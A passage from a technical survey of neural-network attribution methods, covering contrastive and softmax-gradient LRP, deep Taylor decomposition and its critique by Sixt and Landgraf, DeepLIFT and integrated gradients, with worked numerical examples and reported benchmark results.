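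Samek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a picture of a train and the class "passenger car", meaning a railway carriage. When LRP explains the logit, both the carriage and the locomotive receive positive relevance. When it explains the log-odds, the locomotive's relevance becomes negative, because the locomotive is evidence for the class "locomotive" and so lowers the probability of "passenger car". Both maps can be right. Locomotives and carriages usually appear together, so the locomotive may well raise the passenger-car logit while raising the locomotive logit more.

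If the user wants to compare a class with one particular rival, the difference between their two logits is enough. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes this difference to concepts instead of pixels. It finds the concepts by factorizing the activations of an intermediate layer into non-negative parts, and counts a concept as important if that concept changes the network's preference for one of the two classes over the other.

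### Why it matters when the subtraction happens

Softmax-gradient LRP and an explanation of the log-odds use the same proportions between classes, but they can produce different maps. Wang and Wang object that using the softmax gradient only as the initial relevance is "insufficiently justified". This use is questionable because a gradient and a relevance are different quantities. For gradient × input, a gradient of −0.953 on an output with logit 3 corresponds to a relevance of 3 × (−0.953) ≈ −2.86. Softmax-gradient LRP instead gives that output an initial relevance of −0.953 (up to scale), which the propagation rule then divides up. It therefore compares the *share* of each class's score that comes from a neuron, whereas the log-odds depend on the *amount*.

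The three equivalent versions of the hand-worked network from the previous section, in which A always leads B by h₁, show what can go wrong. With two classes, the softmax-gradient start and the evenly spread contrastive start are both proportional to (1, −1). The z⁺-rule then gives:

| Logits of A and B | Map from the start (1, −1) | Map of the lead z_A − z_B |
|---|---|---|
| 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂ | (0.10, −0.10, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
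| 2h₁ and h₁ | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2h₁ + 6h₂ and h₁ + 6h₂ | (0.03, −0.03, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

In the first version, h₂ supplies 60% of A's score and 75% of B's, so the contrastive map counts it as evidence against A, even though it adds the same amount to both. In the second version, h₁ supplies 100% of both scores, so the shares cancel and the map is blank, although h₁ contributes 2 to A and only 1 to B. A contrastive start that sums to zero therefore doesn't remove the arbitrary shift shared by all logits, at least under the z⁺-rule.

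Starting from the logits, with 5 on A and −4 on B, fixes these three cases. It fails when the last layer has negative weights and the z⁺-rule is applied to that layer too. For example, class C has the logit h₁ − h₂ = −2, so the lead of A over C to be explained is 5 − (−2) = 7.

Subtracting the weights first gives a lead of (2h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) = h₁ + 2h₂. Of this, h₁ contributes 1 and h₂ contributes 6, which the z⁺-rule passes down as (3, 4, 0).

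If we compute the maps separately and subtract them afterwards, A gives the hidden neurons (2, 3). C starts from −2, all of which goes to h₁, because the rule discards C's negative weight on h₂. The difference is (4, 3), and the inputs get (5, 2, 0).

Both maps sum to 7, but the second ranks x₁ above x₂ and the first does the opposite. The first is the better account of the difference, since h₂ raised A by 3 and lowered C by 3, while h₁ supported both classes. In general,

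max(0, w_A − w_C) ≠ max(0, w_A) − max(0, w_C)

The backward pass is linear in its starting signal but not in the weights. With the logit as the starting signal, however, the generic step is linear in the last layer's weights, so subtracting one class from the other before or after the backward pass gives the same result.

Zhang and colleagues tested a variant whose lower accuracy shows the value of normalizing at every neuron, not the size of this effect. The variant computed the original and negated maps separately, scaled each to the same total and then subtracted. Its accuracy on the harder VOC images was 58.1%, against 72.3% for the full method, but it also left out the division that makes each neuron's fractions sum to one. Passing down the contrast without that division or any rescaling scored 41.6%. With the division in place, the negated weights affect only the top layer, and subtracting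 just below it or at the very end gives the same map.

### Masking the most relevant patch

Gu and colleagues tested contrastive LRP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They computed a map for the correct class, found its highest point, replaced the 9×9 patch around that point with the average of the same pixels across the dataset, and measured how far that class's score dropped. The methods they compared included guided backpropagation, a gradient method that blocks negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass.

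| Average drop | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| Contrastive LRP, even spread | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |

The contrast increased the drop by 25–29% on AlexNet but by only 4–5% on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did much better on VGG-16, although Gu and colleagues say that its maps don't depend properly on the class. The test therefore can't mainly be measuring class discrimination. Most ImageNet photographs have one dominant object, which usually belongs to the correct class, so a method can score well by finding the pixels that matter most to the network for any class.

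The contrast did separate hidden neurons in their other experiment, which used a photograph of a toyshop and eight active neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer. Plain LRP gave nearly identical maps for these neurons, while the negated-weight form highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Masking the patch found for one neuron usually reduced that neuron's activation more than masking the patches found for the others.

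Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test with VGG-16 on 50,000 images, using patches from 1×1 to 9×9 pixels and measuring the drop in probability. For the correct class, softmax-gradient LRP beat ordinary and contrastive LRP at every size. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM's coarse class map with the fine detail of guided backpropagation, did slightly better with patches of 5×5 or larger.

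They recognized that a map might do well on this test just by finding the most prominent object, so they repeated it for the second most probable class. Softmax-gradient LRP came first at every patch size, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind even contrastive LRP. Masking the highest point of the ordinary LRP map made the second class *more* probable, presumably because that point lay on the main object and masking it weakened the competing class. Although it still checks only one point per map, this second test is better evidence for contrastive starts than the test on the correct class, because a map that always highlights the main object fails it.

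In a localization test that covered more of each map, Iwana and colleagues kept a varying percentage of the positively relevant pixels, strongest first, and counted how many lay inside the object's bounding box. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when they kept less than 67% of these pixels, and softmax-gradient LRP was more accurate above that. Guided Grad-CAM's strongest pixels were thus more reliably inside the box, but more of its weaker ones fell outside.

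Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the penalties for the other classes overwhelmed the target's own relevance. Contrastive LRP failed on the same kinds of image and had more trouble with the water ouzel, one of about 60 bird classes in ImageNet. This fits the limitation Gu and colleagues acknowledge, that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

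### What the cut at zero removes

Contrastive excitation backprop, contrastive LRP and softmax-gradient LRP all discard negative relevance at the end. In the two LRP methods, either the starting relevance sums to zero or the two maps have equal totals. Under conservation, the negative and positive values therefore have the same total size, and discarding the negative ones removes half of the map's absolute relevance. In a map for "zebra", the elephant then looks the same as the empty sky, although the elephant is evidence for a competing class and the sky is irrelevant. The negative relevance of the locomotive in the passenger-car example would also disappear.

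Wang and Wang tested whether the negative regions contain useful information. They used Grad-CAM without its usual step of setting negative values to zero, on a VGG-16 trained to recognize the 200 bird species. They selected images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred everything except the positive or the negative region for that class, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network they trained themselves.

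| Share of the second class | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive region kept, plain map | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive region kept, weighted contrast | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative region kept, plain map | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative region kept, weighted contrast | 0.137 | 0.199 |

With the weighted contrast, keeping only the negative region cut the class's share to half or two thirds of its original value, so that region was evidence against the class. With the plain map, keeping only the negative region raised the share about as much as keeping the positive region did, so the sign of a plain logit map was of little use for telling these two classes apart. The plain map's sign was also of little use for one photograph of a black-footed albatross that the network mistook for a northern fulmar. Blurring the negative region of the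 plain albatross map reduced the probability of "albatross" from 0.221 to below 0.05, while blurring the negative region of the contrastive map raised it to 0.835.

If two classes dominate, a user can recover much of the discarded negative part of one class's map by explaining the other class. For logits of 4, 3 and 0, the softmax-gradient start for the second class is (−0.191, 0.195, −0.004), which is nearly the negative of the start for the first, so the positive part of one map is nearly the negative part of the other. This no longer works when three or more classes have substantial probability, and it is then safer to keep the signs and draw them in two colours.

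The signs still need some care. Eriksson and colleagues closely reproduced the numbers in the blurring test, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than Wang and Wang's. They suspect the maps were drawn differently, but Wang and Wang did not describe in detail how they drew theirs. When Eriksson and colleagues adapted another gradient method, FullGrad, to keep its signs, every map came out entirely negative. Setting negative values to zero at that point would have left the maps blank, and they showed a contrast only after rescaling.

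## The reference point at each neuron and the rules it gives

After choosing which output to explain, a user still needs a rule for dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. At first, people chose this rule mostly by trial and error. Five months after LRP appeared, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to derive it. The method, called *deep Taylor decomposition*, picks a *root point* for each neuron, which is a set of incoming activations at which the neuron's value would be zero. It then calculates how much each activation contributed to the difference between that point and the neuron's actual input. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published the paper in 2017.

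### Expanding a whole network

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point x̃ by its value and slopes there:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε

The term ε, which is unrelated to the stabilizer, is the error of the straight-line approximation. If x̃ is a root, f(x̃) is zero, so the terms of the sum divide f(x) among the inputs, apart from ε. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root would be the same photograph with only the building blurred, because the trees and sky are then unchanged and get no relevance.

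Different roots can give completely different maps. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the value 6 at (2, 3). Expanding it at (2, 0) assigns all 6 to x₂, and expanding it at (0, 3) assigns all 6 to x₁. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so neither input gets anything and all 6 goes into ε. Samek and colleagues (2022) use this function as an example that a Taylor expansion can't explain near the origin, because the two inputs matter only jointly.

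For a deep network, finding a good root is also hard. Searching for the nearest one is slow, and the search can get stuck. An image with thousands of pixels has many roots, but few of them look like real photographs, and networks can behave erratically on inputs that don't. A ReLU network without biases has one root that is easy to find, because shrinking all input values towards zero keeps every active neuron active and takes the output to zero. Using this root gives gradient × input as the relevance map. But an almost blank image is usually far from the photograph, and Samek and colleagues blame that distance for spurious negative relevance.

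Montavon and colleagues measured how much relevance such an expansion loses in a network with one hidden layer. They trained the network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. When they expanded the whole network near its closest root, the sum of the relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average. Their search for the root stopped once the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value, which accounts for at most about 10 of the 24.5.

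Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time. A single neuron is simple enough that a formula gives its roots.

### A root for a single neuron

Suppose a neuron has the value max(0, w·x + b) and its relevance equals its value. While the neuron is active, its relevance is a linear function of its inputs, so ε is zero. The roots of this function are all the points where w·x + b = 0. They form a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three, so there are infinitely many to choose from.

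Montavon and colleagues choose one by fixing a search direction v. Starting from x, they move along v until the neuron's value reaches zero, which happens at

x̃ = x − ((w·x + b) / (w·v)) v

The slope of the neuron with respect to input i is w_i. Multiplying it by the distance x_i − x̃_i gives the relevance of input i:

w_i (x_i − x̃_i) = (v_i w_i / Σ_i' v_i' w_i') · (w·x + b)

Each input's share is therefore proportional to v_i w_i. For a whole layer, in which neuron j has relevance R_j and its own direction v_j, the rule becomes

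R_i = Σ_j ( v_ij w_ij / Σ_i' v_i'j w_i'j ) · R_j

Only the direction of v matters, because its length cancels. The shares add up to one for every direction that leads to a root, so conservation does not help to choose between these directions.

The table shows five choices for a neuron with x = (3, 1), w = (1, −2) and b = 0. Its value is 3 − 2 = 1, and its relevance is also 1. *LRP-0* is the usual name for the generic step without a stabilizer.

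| Rule | Search direction v_i | v | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | x_i | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (1 + γ)x_i if w_i > 0, otherwise x_i | (6, 1) | (1.5, 0.75) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| z⁺-rule | x_i if w_i > 0, otherwise 0 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| w²-rule | w_i | (1, −2) | (2.8, 1.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Bounded inputs, 0 to 4 | x_i − 0 if w_i > 0, x_i − 4 if w_i < 0 | (3, −3) | (8/3, 4/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |

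All five root points lie on the line x₁ = 2x₂, and all five maps sum to 1, but the relevance of x₂ ranges from −2 to 0.8. Both extremes are correct because each compares the input with a different root point. The weight on x₂ is −2, so its actual value of 1 lowers the neuron's value by 2 compared with x₂ = 0 and raises it by 0.8 compared with x₂ = 1.4.

### Where each direction comes from

**LRP-0** moves straight towards the origin (v = x), so the shares are proportional to x_i w_i, which is the generic step. If the bias is negative, the search reaches a root before the origin. With b = −0.5, for example, the neuron's value is 0.5 and the root is (1.5, 0.5), halfway to the origin. The denominator of the derived rule doesn't include the bias, so the inputs receive exactly the neuron's relevance in total.

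With a positive bias such as b = 1, the neuron still has the value 1 at the origin, so the search has to continue to (−3, −1). A layer of ReLU neurons below could never produce these negative values. Montavon and colleagues therefore derive their rules only for biases of zero or less. In trained networks, they treat each positive bias as an extra input that receives a share of the relevance.

**The z⁺-rule** guarantees a root that ReLU neurons could produce. It reduces only the activations with positive weights, until the negative contributions and the bias cancel the remaining positive ones and the neuron's output reaches zero. No activation drops below zero along the way. The rule distributes relevance in proportion to x_i w_i⁺. Inputs that inhibit the neuron receive none because they have the same values at the root as in the actual input, and only inputs that differ between the two can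 receive relevance.

**The γ-rule** lies between LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule. It comes from *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and it multiplies the search direction by 1 + γ wherever the weight is positive:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i' a_i' (w_i'j + γ w_i'j⁺) ) · R_j

The γ-rule is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0. As γ grows, the root in the example moves along the line from (0, 0) towards (2, 1), the root of the z⁺-rule. The map is (2.14, −1.14) at γ = 0.25 and (1.06, −0.06) at γ = 10.

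**The w²-rule** uses the nearest root. The shortest way to the line of roots is at a right angle to it, which is the direction of the weights, so v = w and

R_i = Σ_j ( w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j² ) · R_j

In the example, this root is 0.45 from the input, while the origin is 3.16 away. The input values affect the result only through the neuron's relevance, and the shares are the neuron's squared slopes, a common measure of sensitivity. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2016), a short summary of the method, describes the rule as sensitivity multiplied by saliency, meaning the strength of the neuron's activation.

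However, the nearest root may be an impossible input. For x = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1), the nearest root is (−0.5, 0.5), which is possible if the inputs can be any real numbers but not if they are ReLU activations, which can't be negative.

**The bounded-input rule** is meant for pixels, which have a smallest value l ≤ 0 and a largest value h ≥ 0. The search heads for the worst possible image from the neuron's point of view, in which every pixel with a positive weight is at l and every pixel with a negative weight is at h. With w⁻ = min(0, w), pixel i gets a share of neuron j's relevance in proportion to

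n_ij = (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻

and the rule is

R_i = Σ_j ( n_ij / Σ_i' n_i'j ) · R_j

Neither term of n_ij can be negative. Unlike LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule, the rule can also give relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. If the example neuron receives (3, 0), its value is 3, and LRP-0 and the z⁺-rule both give (3, 0). The bounded-input rule gives (0.82, 2.18), with most of the relevance on the dark pixel. This makes sense for a filter that detects a bright area next to a dark one, because both areas must be present. Montavon and colleagues gave this explanation for the relevance they found on both sides of a volcano's outline in a photograph.

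They also compared the w²-rule and the bounded-input rule on the one-layer digit network. Both produced somewhat blurred maps, but only the bounded-input rule's maps lined up properly with the digits.

### From one neuron to many layers

So far the neuron's relevance was its own value. In a deep network it also depends on the layers above, and a Taylor expansion needs to know how it would change with the activations below. Montavon and colleagues assume that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive factor, R_j = a_j c_j, and that c_j stays roughly the same between the actual input and the root. Then

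R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i (c_j w_ij) + c_j b_j)

This is an ordinary neuron whose weights and bias are all multiplied by c_j. Because c_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the shares, it cancels, and the one-neuron rules apply unchanged to deep networks.

The argument has to work again one layer further down. Under the z⁺-rule, the relevance of neuron i is its activation a_i times

c_i = Σ_j ( w_ij⁺ R_j / Σ_i' a_i' w_i'j⁺ )

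Montavon and colleagues argue in the 2016 summary that c_i hardly changes with a_i, because a_i is only one of many terms in each sum.

Gu and colleagues objected to treating this factor as a constant, and the formula gives grounds for the objection. The activation a_i is in the denominator, and it also affects R_j. In the hand-worked network with inputs (1, 2, 0), the factor of x₁ for class A works out as

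c₁ = 7 − 2x₂ / x₁

as long as x₃ is zero and both hidden neurons are active. It is 3 at the actual input and 5 if x₁ doubles. A network with only three inputs exaggerates the effect, and the dilution that Montavon and colleagues describe is real. It is weakest where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because a small change in one input can then be a large change relative to a_j, however many inputs there are.

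The assumption holds exactly for LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, because the factor is then the gradient, which doesn't change until some neuron switches on or off. LRP-0, which gives gradient × input in such a network, is therefore the rule that best fits the assumption.

Montavon and colleagues also trained a small extra model to predict the relevance of a layer's neurons from the activations below, then decomposed its prediction. On a digit network with two hidden layers, the total relevance in the resulting maps differed from the output by 6.0 on average, compared with 0.0 for the version that assumes a constant factor and 14.7 for a Taylor expansion of the whole network. The 0.0 is not evidence for the assumption, because the shares add up to one whether or not c_j is constant. The maps from the two deep Taylor versions looked about equally good, and for large ImageNet networks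 Montavon and colleagues used the one that needs no training.

### The critique by Sixt and Landgraf

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie* (2020), found that the maps from deep Taylor decomposition and most similar methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. This is odd for deep Taylor decomposition, which has a mathematical derivation. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) re-examined that derivation and concluded that it hardly restricts the maps.

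They first consider roots that stay put when the input changes slightly. In a ReLU network, the whole chain of expansions then collapses into

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and R(x̃) is the relevance left over at the root, ideally zero. This is gradient × input with the input measured from x̃. Going layer by layer has gained nothing, and the noisy gradient of the whole network, which deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid, is back. The theory permits such roots. Choosing one fixed root for each linear region, meaning each set of inputs over which the network is a single linear function, would even save work.

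If the root moves with the input, the map depends on how the root moves, and the theory gives no rule for this. For example, let a small network have h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₃ and output h₁ − h₂. For the input (1, 1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. Any point where h₁ and h₂ are equal is a root of the output.

With the fixed root (0, 0), h₁ has relevance 2 and h₂ has −1, and the inputs get (1, 1, −1). Now use the root (r, r) instead, with

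r = x₃ + k(x₁ − x₂)

where k is any number. At this input r is 1, so h₁ has relevance 2 − 1 = 1 and h₂ has none. As a function of the inputs, the relevance of h₁ is

h₁ − r = (1 − k)x₁ + (1 + k)x₂ − x₃

This is zero at the origin, and expanding it there gives the map (1 − k, 1 + k, −1). With k = 0 the map is (1, 1, −1) again, but with k = 3 it is (−2, 4, −1). Although the inputs x₁ and x₂ have the same value and the same role in this network, a suitable k can divide their total of 2 between them in any way, and every root used is still a genuine root.

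The critique's point is that nothing in the theory rules out such roots, even though nobody would choose them in practice. Sixt (2024) summarizes the critique in a thesis, saying that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input. The z⁺-rule avoids both outcomes in deep networks only because its derivation treats c_j as constant, an approximation that leaves out the effect of the roots moving with the input.

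A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within the linear region that contains the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region from which the roots may come, and none of the rules includes a check that its roots stay inside that region.

In the hand-worked network, the w²-rule places the root of h₂ at (−0.5, 0.5, 0). h₁ switches off a third of the way from (1, 2, 0) to that root. This doesn't affect the result here, because for class A the relevance of h₂ equals its own value regardless of h₁. In a deeper network, switching off h₁ could also switch neurons in the layers above on or off, which would change the factor c_j that the derivation holds fixed.

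Requiring biases of zero or less doesn't make the origin a usable root for the network either. If every bias is −1, all neurons are off at the origin. The output there is zero, as a root requires, but all the slopes are zero too, so an expansion at the origin would give every input zero relevance. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the regions, but each further layer would add higher-order derivatives, and it is unclear how these behave.

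### How often the roots leave the region

Sixt and Landgraf tested the rules on a network with 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLU neurons. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases and did not train it, because a single counterexample was enough. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and explicitly calculated the root points for LRP-0, the γ-rule with γ = 1, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule. Their relevances matched those from Captum, a widely used software library, to within 10⁻⁸.

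Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, so the gradient at an admissible root point must match the gradient at the input. The two matched in 38.70% of cases for the γ-rule, and none of the other three rules reached 100%. Points in different regions can also have the same gradient, so the share of admissible roots could be even lower.

They also checked whether the network's output was different at the root point. A root point that leaves the output unchanged can't explain that output, so the expected share of such points was 0%. The measured share for the γ-rule was 13.85%.

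These results refute the claim that the roots are valid in general, but they provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs in a trained image network. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse there because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Judging the rules by their results

Someone can defend these rules even after giving up their derivation. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* presents deep Taylor decomposition as a justification of LRP, but Sixt and Landgraf also quote its advice to ask the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. On this view, researchers can use root points to find candidate rules, then choose among them by looking at the maps they produce.

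Some of the benefits are real. One of them is continuity, meaning that similar inputs should get similar maps. Take f = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute for non-negative inputs as

f = ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½ max(0, x₁ + x₂)

At (1.01, 1), gradient × input gives (1.01, 0), and at (1, 1.01) it gives (0, 1.01), so a tiny change in the inputs moves all of the relevance from one to the other. The z⁺-rule gives (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) at the same points. This stability is a good reason to prefer the z⁺-rule, and it doesn't depend on where the roots lie.

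Continuity rules out some bad relevance maps but doesn't identify a good one. The same function can also be built as max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the z⁺-rule then gives (0.01, 1) at (1.01, 1). This map is just as continuous, but it assigns nearly all the relevance to the smaller input.

Montavon and colleagues started from formal criteria that are even weaker. They call a map *consistent* if it conserves the output and contains no negative relevance. They point out that a map is consistent even if it spreads the output evenly over all pixels or puts it all on the first pixel.

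Judging rules by how their maps look gives different answers for different networks. In the 2015 paper, one LRP setting that also passes on negative relevance worked well on CaffeNet, but it made the maps for GoogLeNet too sparse and produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Deep Taylor maps looked similar in all these cases, which is an advantage. But the LRP maps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

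Sixt and Landgraf provide the most damaging example. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects, and it reached 93.47% accuracy. The z⁺-rule had previously done well on a benchmark of this kind because its maps highlighted the object the question was about. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with maps for a different question. The maps clearly changed when the question changed, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

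This happened because the network is designed to combine the question with every pair of image regions. The question therefore affects the activations before the backward pass begins, and relevance follows those activations to the right object. A benchmark that checks only whether the map highlights this object would not detect a change to the last layer that made the network label every sphere a cube.

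So the defence is legitimate, but it makes the rules only as trustworthy as the tests used to select them. Montavon and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was still an open question how best to measure the quality of a decomposition. The root points still help interpret a map, even if they don't justify it. Anyone who knows that the z⁺-rule leaves inhibiting inputs unchanged, or that LRP-0 compares with zero, can ask whether that comparison suits the data.

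Later work still uses deep Taylor decomposition. *AttnLRP* (2024) uses it to derive rules for the attention layers of transformers. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that roots can lie outside the linear region and uses gradient descent and constrained optimization to find better ones. It reports much better explanations for a range of classifiers. This addresses the problem of distant roots, but the relevance map now depends on the objective and constraints of the optimization.

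## Comparing the input with a chosen reference input

Deep Taylor decomposition gives each neuron its own root point, and these points need not all come from the same input. Other methods use a single *reference input* for the whole network, such as a black image, and divide the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and the reference among the input features.

### Passing back differences

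Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a method of this kind called DeepLIFT. Its user runs the reference input x⁰ forward and records every activation. With Δ for an actual value minus its reference value, the relevances have to satisfy

Σ_i R_i = f(x) − f(x⁰) = Δf

This is conservation again, except that the backward pass starts from the change in the target's logit and not from the logit itself.

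DeepLIFT passes this difference back with *multipliers*. If neuron i accounts for the amount C_ij of the difference in neuron j, its multiplier is

m_ij = C_ij / Δa_i

A multiplier is like a derivative over a finite step, and multipliers combine by the same chain rule, which multiplies them along each path from an input to the output and then adds the products. The input's relevance is this sum times Δx_i.

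For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. The bias drops out because it is the same in both forward passes. For a ReLU, the *Rescale rule* gives the multiplier

m = Δa_j / Δz_j

which is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point. If the two are very close, the derivative takes its place.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one ReLU to show where gradients fail:

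y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 0 too, although x is the only input and the output is 1. DeepLIFT's answer depends on the reference:

| | Reference x⁰ = 0 | Reference x⁰ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference | 0 | 1 |
| Δx | 2 | 1 |
| Change in the ReLU's sum | −2 | −1 |
| Change in the ReLU's activation | −1 | 0 |
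| Multiplier of the ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relevance of x | 1 | 0 |

The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their signs cancel. Both relevances are right, because raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, and raising it from 1 to 2 leaves the output unchanged.

Biases cause a related problem. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 1 at x = 11. Gradient × input assigns a relevance of 11 to x and −10 to the bias, while DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 assigns 1 to x. At x = 10 both methods give x a relevance of 0, so the relevance from gradient × input jumps by 10 as x crosses the threshold, while the relevance from DeepLIFT rises continuously.

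### Inputs that matter only together

The Rescale rule has trouble with the smaller of two non-negative numbers, which a network can compute as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

For the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU's sum and activation are both 1, so its multiplier is 1. x₁ receives 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, and the map is (0, 2). The map doesn't show that the output would also drop to 0 if x₁ did.

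Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, *RevealCancel*, splits Δz into its positive part Δz⁺ and its negative part Δz⁻. It measures the effect of each part once without the other and once with it, and takes the average. With φ for the ReLU, the positive part's effect is

Δa⁺ = ½ [φ(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − φ(z⁰)] + ½ [φ(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − φ(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

and swapping the signs gives Δa⁻. Each part then has its own multiplier. In the example Δz⁺ = 3 and Δz⁻ = −2, so Δa⁺ = ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2 and Δa⁻ = 0 + ½ · (1 − 3) = −1. Subtracting these from the direct contributions, 3 and 0, gives the map (1, 1).

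The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, shares a joint gain among players by averaging over the orders in which they can join. (1, 1) is not clearly better than (0, 2), since a small change in x₁ has no effect at (3, 2). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between two such results for this function "somewhat subjective".

But (0, 2) is misleading if a network has to detect that two things are both present. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences and trained a network whose tasks included recognizing sequences with binding patterns for both the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes assigned no positive relevance to a strong TAL1 pattern in sequences that had both patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. The researchers kept the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers, where RevealCancel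 made the maps noisier, probably by passing relevance to filters that had not fired.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, divides the same difference f(x) − f(x⁰), but does so by averaging ordinary gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input:

R_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x⁰ + t(x − x⁰)) dt

In the one-ReLU network with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and x again gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, while DeepLIFT takes one backward pass. But the integrated gradients map depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. For example, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal for non-negative inputs. At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5,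 −0.5) for both versions, while the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

### Four methods as modified gradients

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LRP with the ε-stabilized rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are both gradient calculations in disguise. The ordinary chain rule multiplies weights by the slopes φ′(z) of the nonlinear functions. Replacing these slopes with another factor gives the other methods (ε is small enough to ignore here):

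| Method | Factor at each nonlinear function | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | φ′(z) | x |
| LRP-0 | φ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (φ(z) − φ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |
| Integrated gradients | φ′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line | x − x⁰ |

For a ReLU, φ(z)/z equals the slope, so LRP-0 and gradient × input agree in ReLU networks. They also agree when the network has biases, as long as LRP-0 includes them in the denominator.

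With other functions, the two methods give different results. For the S-shaped function tanh at z = 3, the slope is 0.01, while φ(z)/z, the average slope between 0 and 3, is 0.33. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio φ(z)/z becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's maps for sigmoid networks concentrated on a few inputs and were not meaningful.

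The table also shows why LRP-0 implies a reference of zero. LRP-0 multiplies by x, which equals x − x⁰ when x⁰ = 0, and gradient × input is the first-order estimate of f(x) − f(0). In a ReLU network without biases, this estimate is exact, every activation at the zero input is zero, and all four methods give the same map. With biases, LRP-0 still measures each input from zero, but its relevances may not add up to f(x) − f(0). In the one-ReLU network, it gives x = 2 no relevance, although f(2) and f(0) differ by 1. The first DeepLIFT preprint, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), attributes DeepLIFT's better results compared with LRP to non-zero biases.

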